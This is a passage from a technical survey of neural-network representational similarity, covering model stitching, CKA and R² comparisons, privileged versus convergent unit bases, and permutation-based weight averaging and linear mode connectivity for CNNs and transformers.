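Direct matching can reproduce activations well but still fail at the task. For example, suppose one of the receiver's units, b, is active only for cats, and the next layer computes ReLU(b − 8), so its output is nonzero only when b exceeds 8. The sender's closest unit, a, is only roughly similar to b.

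| Image | a | b | Least-squares map, 5a − 2.5 | Alternative map, 9a − 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Lorry | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −9 |

The least-squares map has an R² of 0.67, but its value for the cat is below 8, so the next layer doesn't respond to the cat. The alternative map has an R² of −0.09, yet with it the next layer responds only to the cat. Task-loss matching would select the alternative, because an error of 9 on the ship doesn't affect the output.

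Csiszárik and colleagues observed the same conflict in Tiny-10. When they started from the least-squares map and continued training on the task, the stitched network's performance improved while R² fell. R² had to fall because the least-squares map maximizes it on the data used to fit the map. CKA between the translated activations and the receiver's own also declined.

Csiszárik and colleagues found a related difference when they limited the map to 4, 8 or 16 independent directions. Maps trained on the task did better than the best least-squares maps of the same size, so the directions with the most variance aren't always the most useful ones. This is a problem for SVCCA, which discards directions with little variance. Sparse maps also kept more accuracy when trained on the task.

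### Starting from the least-squares solution

Task-loss matching has its own difficulty, which is that gradient descent can settle on a poor map even if a good one exists, making the stitching penalty too high. The receiver's upper layers are nonlinear, so the error has more than one minimum as a function of the map's weights. A random starting map also gives those layers activations unlike any they received in training.

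Csiszárik and colleagues avoided this by starting from the least-squares map, which they calculated with a formula instead of training. This map already gives the upper layers approximately their usual activations, so training on the task only has to correct the errors that affect the output. They tested the method by fitting maps between Tiny-10 networks from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts. Most reached similar accuracy, but some random starts got stuck, while the least-squares starts did consistently well.

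Li and colleagues had trouble with their mapping layers from conv3 onwards. The cause may have been poor local minima, as Csiszárik and colleagues believe, or slow convergence, and calculating the least-squares map avoids both. Direct matching then worked reasonably well in many deep layers of other networks, which suggests that the problem in AlexNet was in fitting the mapping layers.

A successful map may not be unique. Csiszárik and colleagues took pairs of successful maps that had been trained from different random starts and averaged their weights in various proportions. The averaged maps worked about as well as the originals at most layers of Tiny-10, but not at the first three. In those layers, quite different maps could make the same two networks compatible, so the weights of any one map are poor evidence of which units correspond.

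### Lowering CKA without losing accuracy

Csiszárik and colleagues also showed that a representation can change considerably, as measured by CKA, without any loss of function. They stitched a ResNet to itself and initialized the stitching layer as the identity map, so the stitched network started out identical to the original. They then trained the stitching layer to keep accuracy high while minimizing CKA between the original and transformed activations. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy remained essentially unchanged. For comparison, the average CKA after matching two separately trained ResNets was 0.92.

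This experiment uses only one trained network and a map designed to lower the score. It shows that a CKA of 0.7 is compatible with full performance, but not that two separately trained networks with that score are interchangeable. Bansal and colleagues' results for different seeds and for SimCLR are more natural cases.

### Linear maps between different architectures

Most of these pairs had the same architecture. Csiszárik and colleagues say that Bansal and colleagues stitched a transformer to a residual network, but the pairs that Bansal and colleagues report differ only in width, if at all. The best evidence from this period on different architectures comes from work published a year earlier, which directly matched only the last layer before the classifier.

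In *Inception and ResNet features are (almost) equivalent*, Draper, Beveridge and McNeely-White (2020) found that an affine map could approximate ResNet's features from Inception's and, slightly less well, Inception's from ResNet's. In *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020) extended the comparison to ten ImageNet networks, ranging from the small MobileNet-v2 to large networks designed by automated search. They fitted each map on the 1.3 million training images, without using the labels or the classifiers' weights, then passed the translated features to the receiving network's classifier.

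Accuracy fell by a median of 1.9% relative to the sender's own accuracy, and by no more than 11.6% for any pair. ResNet-v2-152's classifier reached 79.6% accuracy with features from Inception-v4, about 0.9 points higher than the 78.7% it reached with its own. Inception-v4's classifier reached 76.4% with features from ResNet-v2-152, about 4 points lower than the intact Inception-v4's 80.4%. With an untrained network as the sender, accuracy was about 5% at best.

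McNeely-White and colleagues also prove that accuracy alone would be weak evidence here. Suppose two networks compute their outputs as C_A f_A(x) and C_B f_B(x), where f is the vector of features and C is the matrix of a linear classifier. If the rows of C_B are linearly independent, it has a right inverse C_B⁺, for which C_B C_B⁺ is the identity. Choosing the map M = C_B⁺ C_A gives

C_B M f_A(x) = C_B C_B⁺ C_A f_A(x) = C_A f_A(x).

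The stitched network then produces exactly the sender's outputs whatever f_B is, even random noise. McNeely-White and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the maps to the features alone, so they could get a good result only if the features were related.

Task-loss matching lacks this protection at the last layer. A linear classifier on DINO's features is about 75% accurate, so some linear map from those features into the supervised ResNet-50's last layer must do as well. A low penalty at that depth therefore shows little more than that the categories are linearly separable in the sender's features. This argument doesn't apply to the middle of a network, where several nonlinear layers still have to process the translated activations.

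A second experiment removed the shared classifier. McNeely-White and colleagues took four face-recognition networks that differed in design, training photographs or both. Such networks decide whether two photographs show the same person by comparing their feature vectors. The researchers used 2,700 pairs of photographs of the same person to fit maps from one network's features to another's. They then tested the maps on new pairs by comparing the first network's translated features with the second network's own features. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0% from the first network's original level of about 99%, and it was close to chance without a map. Fitting the maps used information about identity, but it didn't involve a classifier that could make success automatic.

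Both experiments concern the end of the network, where similar training objectives most strongly push features to be similar. They don't show whether the middle layers of an Inception network and a ResNet could be swapped.

### What changed from 2015

Lenc and Vedaldi had already trained the stitching layer on the task in their original experiments, with a penalty of seven points at conv5 even when both networks had trained on ImageNet. In 2021, Bansal and Csiszárik and their colleagues added pairs of networks that differed only in the random choices made in training, several modern designs, an untrained control and a more reliable way of fitting the map. Under those conditions, the deep layers could be aligned too.

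Units at conv4 still match poorly, but this no longer suggests that networks become incompatible in the middle. When networks share the same design and task, task-loss matching usually works almost equally well at every depth. Its worst result is at ResNet-20's first convolution, and the middle layers have no general advantage.

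## 2022-2025: what a successful stitch does and does not prove

The strongest stitching results of 2021 came from maps trained on the task. Such a map can produce any pattern that leads the upper layers to the right label, including patterns that no real image would cause in the intact receiver. If maps often work this way, a low stitching penalty is weak evidence that two networks have the same representation. Starting in 2022, several groups tested this by stitching together layers that should not match.

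### Late layers can replace early ones

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, each with 10 to 18 layers and an accuracy above 90%. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs, joining every block of the sender to every block of the receiver and resizing the grids where necessary. Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding layers.

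Hernandez and colleagues found that accuracy was near 90% whenever the sender's layer was at least as deep, relative to its network's length, as the receiver's layer it replaced. They had expected each sender layer to work well at only one position in the receiver, or perhaps at a few neighbouring ones. Even the sender's last block could replace the receiver's first convolution, so the signal passed through almost two whole networks. Replacing a late layer with a much earlier one did not work. The pattern also appeared between ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-34, in both directions.

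Lenc and Vedaldi had found one case of this, in which CaffeNet's conv4 worked in place of its conv2. In these small ResNets it was typical, which makes it hard to treat accuracy as a measure of similarity. If accuracy measured similarity, a network's last block would be about as similar to another network's first layer as to that other network's last layer.

Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might keep all the information the task requires, which for CIFAR-10 is only the image's class, one of ten. Alternatively, the stitching layer might be "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic activations that happen to give the right answer. To test the second explanation, they compared the task-trained maps with maps fitted by direct matching. The task-trained maps usually reproduced the receiver's activations less accurately, but the difference was smaller and less consistent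 than they had expected, and they called the test inconclusive.

### Activations outside the receiver's normal range

Balogh and Jelasity ran a clearer test. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers for CIFAR-10. For each similarity measure, they first checked how often a layer was most similar to itself within its own network, and how often it was most similar to its counterpart in another network of the same design. The table shows the results. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have twelve.

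| Measure | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, two networks | Transformer, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, stitched accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, stitched accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, activation error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Task-loss matching often rated a different layer as a better match for a given layer than the layer itself. This can happen when many layers give a stitched accuracy close to the maximum, because tiny differences then decide which one comes first. The measure therefore can't rank layers by similarity.

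Balogh and Jelasity then checked whether the translated activations looked like the receiver's own. For each layer they trained a detector, a separate classifier that takes that layer's activations as its input. From its class scores z₁ to z₁₀ they calculated an energy,

E = −log Σ exp(zⱼ),

and trained the detector to give low energies to activations from CIFAR-like images and high energies to activations from unrelated images. They reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen translated activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means that the detector can't tell them apart, and 1 means that it always can.

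With task-loss matching, most values were close to 1, even where the stitched network was very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some layers produced activations outside the normal range even when Balogh and Jelasity stitched them to themselves, starting from the identity map. A ResNet with the same grid size at every layer behaved the same way, so resizing was not the cause. With direct matching, activations stayed in the normal range whenever accuracy was high.

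This is good evidence that task-trained maps produce unusual activations, but it doesn't show how unusual. A small shift that affects every image equally could give an AUROC of 1 without much effect on what the activations represent.

Balogh and Jelasity recommend stitching with direct matching instead. They tested whether the distance each measure assigns to two layers correlates with the difference in how accurately a linear classifier can predict the labels from them. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98 for direct matching in all twelve comparisons, but fell as low as 0.63 for CKA and 0.42 for PWCCA. The recommendation is weaker for vision transformers, because direct matching identified the corresponding layer in another network only 12% of the time.

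They still accept a failed task-loss stitch as evidence that two layers are incompatible. That is reasonable only if training found a good map between the layers. Training did not find one when Mai and colleagues first stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2.

### Stitching networks that rely on different cues

Smith and colleagues built pairs of networks known to use different information. They added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One ResNet-18 learned to recognise digits against random colours, and another learned to recognise the colour behind random digits. They then trained and tested the stitch on images in which each digit always had the same colour, so either cue gave the right answer. At every depth they tried, stitching the colour network's lower layers into the digit network gave higher accuracy than the intact digit network's 98%.

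The colour network might still have passed on the shapes of the digits, even though its task did not require them. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and a receiver on greyscale digits. They trained and tested the stitch using only the colour patches, which contained no digits. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with the receiver's usual 99.0% on digits.

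In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself but moved every label up by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. When stitched at the later layers, the network was about as accurate as the original. A network that can distinguish 7s from 8s must represent them differently, yet the stitching layer converted one representation into the other.

Smith and colleagues also stitched larger networks, all ResNet-50s. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet repainted so that texture no longer indicates the category. They made the "noise clusters" without a network, by choosing a random activation pattern for each of 1,000 categories and adding a little noise to create individual examples. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

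| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 4 | Before the last layer | Intact receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Stylized ImageNet | 58% | 62% | 65% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylized ImageNet to ImageNet | 11% | 18% | 30% | 49% | 76% |
| Ten ImageNet classes to birdsong | 15% | 25% | 46% | 88% | 78% |
| Noise clusters to ImageNet | 5% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 76% |

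The birdsong result is less striking because the stitched network beat the intact one only when the stitch was placed just before the last layer. Success there needs only the ten kinds of photograph to be linearly separable. The noise cluster result is harder to dismiss because most of the receiver's layers still come after a stitch at block 3.

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches work because the sender's activations form a tight cluster for each class. A little algebra shows why that could be enough. Let a₁, …, a_c be the centres of the clusters for c classes, and for each class choose an activation tᵢ that the receiver labels correctly. If the centres are affinely independent, which is possible whenever the layer has at least c − 1 units, there is always an affine map with

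M aᵢ + b = tᵢ for every i.

The map sends each cluster to a suitable place, whatever the cluster represents. Convolutional stitching layers have less freedom because they use the same weights at every grid position. In a smaller version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues widened the noise clusters, and accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, as the explanation predicts.

### What the controls can rule out

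Bansal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection with two safeguards, a simple stitching layer and an untrained sender for comparison.

A single linear map can't replace several skipped layers, so its simplicity does limit what it can do. But making the map even simpler doesn't solve the problem. When Smith and colleagues put an L1 penalty on the stitching layer's weights strong enough to dominate the training loss, the colour network still worked in the digit network with at least 99.9% accuracy at every layer. Stronger penalties also damaged stitches from the colour network to itself.

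The untrained control is more useful. In the colour-patch experiment, an untrained sender also reached 100% at every layer, because plain colours remain easy to tell apart after passing through random filters. The control would therefore have shown that this stitch revealed nothing about what the sender had learned. But it can't detect a sender that has learned to separate the classes by a different cue.

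A third control is to stitch a network to itself, as Lenc and Vedaldi did with CaffeNet. When Smith and colleagues stitched the digit network to itself, its accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, so a stitching layer can improve a network without a better sender. They also found that the colour-patch network's lower layers raised the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, while the digit network's lower layers raised the colour-patch network's from 68.6% to 98.5%, so each network seemed better than the other. Mai and colleagues included the self-stitching control for DINOv2 and SigLIP2. At every depth, stitching the two models together gave higher accuracy than stitching either one to itself, so the extra accuracy can't have come from the stitching layer alone.

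The depth of the stitch also matters. Smith and colleagues' explanation requires the sender to have separated the classes already, but Bansal and colleagues point out that classes are hard to separate linearly in early layers. If two networks work together when joined at corresponding layers partway through, the receiver's remaining layers must still separate the classes using the sender's features. An untrained sender is enough for a stitch to work close to the input, and class clusters are enough close to the output, so the most informative stitches are in between, though how many layers that covers will vary between networks.

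### Compatible is not the same as identical

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, turn the dispute into two definitions. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two representations of an input X, and let Y be the label. The representations are functionally similar for this task if

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0,

where I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ gives about the label to someone who already knows Z₁. They are representationally similar if the same holds with the whole input X in place of Y. The second condition implies the first for every task that depends only on the input. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks may agree on everything relevant to the label and keep different details of the image.

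In the coloured-digit images, for example, when each digit always has the same colour, the colour alone determines the label. The colour and digit networks can therefore be functionally similar on those images while representing different things.

Almudévar and Ortega also prove that a perfect stitch in one direction shows only that the sender contains all of the receiver's information about the label. Showing functional similarity requires a second stitch in the opposite direction. Their basic result allows maps of any complexity. With such maps, an early layer could always replace a later one in the same network, because the layers in between are a suitable map. Hernandez and colleagues found the opposite pattern because their maps were linear and their task needed only ten labels.

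Direct matching is closer to a test of sameness, but it can be too strict or too lenient. It can be too strict because the receiver's later layers may amplify a small error. Mai and colleagues fitted maps with activation errors of about 0.001 at the stitch, but the final features differed much more from the receiver's own, especially when the stitch was near the input.

Stitching can also be too lenient. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class. This network was barely better than chance on ordinary images. When they stitched its deep layers into a normal CIFAR-10 network, the stitched network's predictions agreed closely with the normal network's, even with direct matching.

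They therefore designed a stricter test. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations nearly match those for the real image. They fit the stitching layer on these synthetic inputs, using the receiver's response to them as the target, and then test it on real images. The stitching layer should still work if the receiver also treats each synthetic input like the original image. If the two networks ignore different things, the targets are wrong and agreement falls.

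With the pixel-reading sender, agreement quickly fell to chance. It also fell faster with depth for two normal networks with different seeds than for a network stitched to itself, and faster still when the sender had first been trained without labels. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for which test is right. Theirs may be too demanding for some purposes because the altered inputs don't look like photographs, so two networks could process every real image the same way and still fail it.

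### How to read a high accuracy with a low R²

Suppose two classifiers are each 93% accurate, and stitching them together with a map between their middle layers, trained on the task, gives a network that is 92% accurate. The translated activations match the receiving network's own with an R² of only 0.2. This is plausible, because Csiszárik and colleagues found that R² can fall during task training while the stitched network improves.

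At least two situations could produce it. Imagine that the receiver's layer has 100 uncorrelated directions with equal variance.

- The upper layers use only 20 of these directions. The map reproduces those 20 exactly and leaves the other 80 at their means, so it misses 80% of the variance.
- The map outputs the receiver's average activation for the image's class. If a fifth of the layer's variance is between classes, R² is again about 0.2.

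In the first case, the networks share everything that the receiver uses. In the second, the map may only have relabelled some clusters. To distinguish the two cases, one could subtract each class's mean from both sets of activations and recalculate R². It would be zero in the second case, because the map gives the same output for every cat, but would stay above zero in the first as long as the 20 directions vary among cats.

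Before that check, we can conclude that the sender's middle layer contains nearly all the information the receiver needs to name the class, in a form that a linear map can deliver. We can't yet conclude that the sender detects the same features. Nor can we conclude that the representations are different, because the map wasn't trained to reproduce the receiver's activations. The least-squares map must have an R² of at least 0.2 on the images used to fit it, and its R² could be much higher. If it reached 0.8 on new images with little loss of accuracy, a linear map could recover most of the receiver's representation from the sender's.

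### Which earlier claims survive

The 2021 finding that networks with the same design and task are compatible at nearly every depth is still well supported. No later experiment contradicts the reported accuracies, and untrained senders fail in the deeper layers. Bansal and colleagues called the representations of such networks nearly equivalent, meaning that stitching the networks together lowers performance only slightly, and in that sense the claim holds. This doesn't establish the stronger "Anna Karenina" idea that all successful networks develop roughly the same features.

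Lenc and Vedaldi's claims should be limited in a similar way, because their stitches tested only information about the label. The cluster objection applies less to their conv1 result, since classes are still far from separated at that layer, but the result lacks an untrained control.

The claim that more training data produces better layers is safer than it might seem from Smith and colleagues' contradictory pair, because Bansal and colleagues tested senders trained on different amounts of data in the same receiver. Any improvement due to the stitching layer itself should have been similar for all of them.

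The evidence about depth changes the most. Task-loss matching works nearly equally well at every depth, but it also works when a last block replaces a first layer, so it can't show that all depths are equally alike. Li and colleagues' poor unit matches at conv4 are unaffected, because they compared activations directly. Direct matching gives the best evidence of sameness up to a linear map, and Csiszárik and colleagues' results with it are mixed, fairly good for Tiny-10 but poor at several layers of ResNet-20.

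## 2018-2026: are single units shared, or only the spaces they span?

The best-known conclusion of Li and colleagues is that networks share subspaces but not the individual units that span them. Comparing activations directly, without a task-trained stitch, can test this. Their evidence came mainly from AlexNet's first two layers. In 2018, Wang and colleagues found hardly any small groups of units that matched on their own.

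Later work split the claim into two questions. A layer has a privileged basis if its individual units matter, so that rotating its activations makes the network perform worse. Two networks have a convergent basis if training leads both to the same units, in any order. A basis can be privileged without being convergent, because two networks can learn different units and each still perform worse when its activations are rotated.

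### Rotating a trained layer

In a network with no nonlinear steps, single units would have no special role, because the next layer's weights could undo any rotation of a layer's activations. A ReLU prevents this because it acts on each unit separately, turning (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) by 45 degrees first gives about (2.8, 1.4), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0), so the rotated layer computes a different function.

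Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether later layers could adapt to such a change. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, applied a random rotation to the first layer's activations before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained everything above it. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. Retraining could not make up for the rotations. The error grew with depth, and it rose about as much as when the frozen layers had random weights. Rotating one layer at a time also clearly hurt performance, again more in deeper layers.

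The basis is therefore privileged in this network, but other bases may also be good. A random rotation mixes every unit with all the others, and two trained networks may differ by far less than that.

### Scores by map class and depth

Kapoor and colleagues measured how much alignment is lost as the map becomes more restricted. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks from different starting weights, on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, and compared corresponding layers within each pair. They also compared every layer of each design with every layer of the others. To limit computation, they used only the value at the centre of each channel's grid. They scored each map by the correlation between the translated activations and the other network's actual activations, on images not used to fit the map.

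The unrestricted linear map always scored highest, with the best rotation close behind and one-to-one matching well below. All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. Kapoor and colleagues report alignment above 0.5 in the deeper layers. That can only apply to linear maps and rotations, because the lowest one-to-one score in each pair was between 0.20 and 0.29. The small gap between linear maps and rotations means that the two clouds of activations have nearly the same shape and differ mostly in their orientation relative to the units.

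As a baseline for one-to-one matching, Kapoor and colleagues randomly rotated one network's activations and repeated the matching. The rotation preserves the overall shape of the activations but mixes the individual units. In the table, each range runs from the lowest-scoring layer to the highest, and the last column shows how far the original score exceeds the rotated one, layer by layer.

| Networks | Original units | After random rotation | Advantage of original units |
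|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.69 | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.83 | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.28 to 0.77 | 0.24 to 0.66 | 6% to 64% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 2% to 35% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
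| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

The original units almost always match better, so these networks share their axes to some extent, as well as their shape. Kapoor and colleagues call this a strong one-to-one correspondence, which seems overstated for the lowest-scoring layers, where a correlation of 0.2 means that a unit accounts for only 4% of its partner's variance. Shape alone also explains much of even the highest scores.

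In vision transformers, rotating the activations did not measurably change the matching. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a fundamental difference between the two architectures. But they compared the classification token's vector at each layer. That vector belongs to the residual stream, and the transformer's design gives the residual stream no preferred axes. The hidden neurons in the feed-forward step (the part of each layer that processes tokens separately) would be a fairer comparison with convolutional channels, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually.

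### Alignment appears early and weakens on unfamiliar images

When Kapoor and colleagues trained networks for 100 passes through CIFAR-100 and 80 through ImageNet, most of the alignment under rotation appeared within the first pass, long before accuracy levelled off. They got the same result when they compared unfinished networks with fully trained ones. The first convolutional layers hardly changed, and their alignment sometimes fell slightly, because even untrained early layers compute nearly linear functions of the image. In pairs of Pythia-160M, a small, openly released language model, alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined slightly, although Pythia models keep getting better at predicting text up to 300 billion tokens.

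Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics and architecture drive convergence more than the final solution to the task does. The timing suggests this but doesn't settle it, because networks can learn a good deal about the categories in one pass through ImageNet's more than a million labelled images, and the study did not measure when within that pass alignment appears. Morcos and colleagues found that later layers were much less alike in networks trained on shuffled labels than in networks trained on correct ones, which is evidence that input statistics are not the whole explanation. On the other hand, Mehrer and colleagues also found that agreement in the last layer was highest after the first pass.

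Kapoor and colleagues then showed the ImageNet networks 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, photographs with added noise and objects repainted with the wrong texture. Alignment in the early layers stayed about as high as on ordinary photographs, while the deeper layers diverged. The networks were more alike on the image sets they classified more accurately, and this relationship was weak near the input and strengthened with depth. A test on ordinary validation images would therefore miss that two deep layers can respond differently to unusual images.

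### From matching units to averaging weights

Li and colleagues had hoped that matching units would let them average the weights of separate networks. If two networks are reordered copies of each other, putting their units in the same order makes their weights identical, so averaging them has no effect. The averaged network's performance is therefore a possible test of how close the two networks are to being reordered copies.

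Researchers usually test the whole straight line between the two sets of weights θ_A and θ_B:

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, for λ from 0 to 1.

The barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of the two original networks. If it is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. The two-unit networks from the first section both output 5 for the input (2, 1), but a mixture of them outputs 5 + 4λ(1 − λ), which peaks at 6 halfway along the line. If the loss is the squared distance from 5, the barrier is 1. Swapping one network's units before mixing reduces the barrier to 0.

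Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that for sufficiently wide networks, most solutions found by ordinary training belong to a set whose members can have their units permuted so that no barrier remains between any two of them.

Entezari and colleagues could not check this directly, because trying every order of the hidden units is practical only up to about 16 units, which already have about 2 × 10¹³ orders. Instead, they trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between separate networks with those between randomly reordered copies of one network. The two kinds of barrier changed with width and depth in very similar ways.

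This is weaker support than it seems, because random reordering leaves two sets of weights almost unrelated and would probably produce similar barriers even if separately trained networks had no units in common. They also used an algorithm to search for good permutations, and it removed the barrier in some shallow networks trained on handwritten digits. In VGGs and ResNets, it failed even on the reordered copies, for which a perfect permutation exists, so its failure on separately trained networks is not evidence against the conjecture.

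They did prove a limited version for networks with one hidden layer and random weights. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to h^(−1/(2d+4)), where h is the number of hidden units and d the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so halving the bound would take about 2⁶¹⁴⁸ times as many units, too many for the theorem to be useful for networks of realistic size.

### The Git Re-Basin algorithm

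Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, found permutations for much larger networks. One of their methods matches activations, much as Li and colleagues' method did. Another, weight matching, needs no images and pairs units whose incoming and outgoing weights are similar, on the reasoning that such units probably do the same job.

The difficulty is that reordering one layer changes which weights line up in the next. For networks with more than two weight matrices, finding the best permutations for all layers together is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore improve one layer at a time:

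1. Start with network B's units in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Score every possible pair of units, one from A and one from B, by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights.
4. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, which standard algorithms can do exactly, and reorder B's layer accordingly.
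5. Repeat for the other hidden layers in random order, and keep going round until nothing changes.

For layer ℓ, the table of scores in step 3 is

W_ℓ^A P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓ^B)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}^A)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}^B,

where W_ℓ is the matrix of weights leading into layer ℓ, and P_{ℓ−1} and P_{ℓ+1} are the current orders of the layers on either side.

In the two-unit example, network A's first unit has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 2. It scores 0 + 2 = 2 against B's first unit, which has incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weight 1. It scores 2 + 4 = 6 against B's second unit, which has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weight 2. A's second unit scores 3 against B's first unit and 2 against B's second. Keeping the original order gives a total of 2 + 2 = 4 and swapping gives 6 + 3 = 9, so the algorithm swaps A's units, which makes the two networks identical.

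The procedure always ends, usually within seconds or a few minutes, but it may not find the best permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried a third, much slower method that trains the permutation to lower the loss of the averaged network. It did best, but by a fairly small margin.

### Why wide networks are easier to average

All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it between wide ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the first time anyone had done this for separately trained ResNets. A barrier remained at the standard width. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

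Part of the remaining barrier comes from averaging units that match imperfectly. If two units have the same variance and a correlation of r, their average has (1 + r)/2 of that variance, or 65% when r is 0.3. The signal can therefore fade as it passes through the layers of an averaged network. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) renormalised the activations after averaging, and the barrier between two matched ResNet50s trained on ImageNet fell from 76% to 20%.

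Brown and colleagues measured both the barrier and the correlation between matched units in ResNet-20s of up to 32 times the standard width. As width increased, the barrier fell but the correlation stayed nearly constant, so the success with wide networks does not seem to show that width makes units converge.

They found two further signs that something other than matching lowered the barrier. The barrier also fell with width when they did not permute the units, and averaging a trained network with an untrained one, whose weights are pure noise, did less damage in wider networks. Wide networks apparently tolerate noise well enough to keep working after being averaged with a network whose units match poorly. A zero barrier is therefore weak evidence that two networks have the same units.

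Brown and colleagues also found that, except at the narrowest widths, the units of two untrained networks matched better than those of two trained ones. They take this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of units. Their result is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' positive one because the two studies used different baselines. Units in untrained networks may correlate because many of them respond to the same broad properties of an image, such as brightness. Kapoor and colleagues' baseline was a trained network with its activations rotated, which keeps any such shared signal, and the original units still matched better than the rotated ones. So trained networks have some axes in common, but training doesn't bring most units close to a one-to-one match.

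Much of the mismatch seems to start near the input. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues copied the first blocks of one network into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Copying just two blocks greatly increased the correlation between matched units in later layers, both in a modern convolutional network and in a vision transformer. They suspected that the shortcut connections were carrying the early layers' basis into later layers. But making a ResNet-20's shortcut path fully linear changed little, which makes this explanation doubtful.

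If networks were the same set of units in different orders, matching A to B and B to C would also match A to C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that earlier evidence covered only pairs of networks, with a new permutation for each pair. In its experiments with three networks at a time, barriers were lower at greater widths, which is some support for the stronger claim. Given Brown and colleagues' results, tolerance to noise could also explain the lower barriers.

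Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions that no permutation can connect. Connectivity therefore depends on the solutions that training tends to produce, not just on the architecture.

### Transformers need more than permutations

Two transformers can compute the same function yet differ in more than the order of their neurons, so reordering neurons often leaves a high loss barrier between them. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) align each part of the network using transformations that preserve its function. They reorder the hidden neurons in each feed-forward step, match up the attention heads (parallel parts of the attention step), and apply a single rotation to the whole residual stream. Inside a head, a map of the keys can cancel any invertible map of the queries, so they compare the products of the query and key matrices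 instead of the matrices themselves.

After this weight matching, Theus and colleagues trained the transformations to reduce the loss of the mixed network. They found the first linear paths with low or zero barriers between separately trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended the method to larger models and trained transformations for both networks instead of one. It measured the loss barriers below on ImageNet for the vision transformers (ViT) and on Wikipedia text for Pythia.

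| Models | No matching | Weight matching | Trained on one side | Trained on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 6.58 | 6.58 | 2.18 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 14M | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

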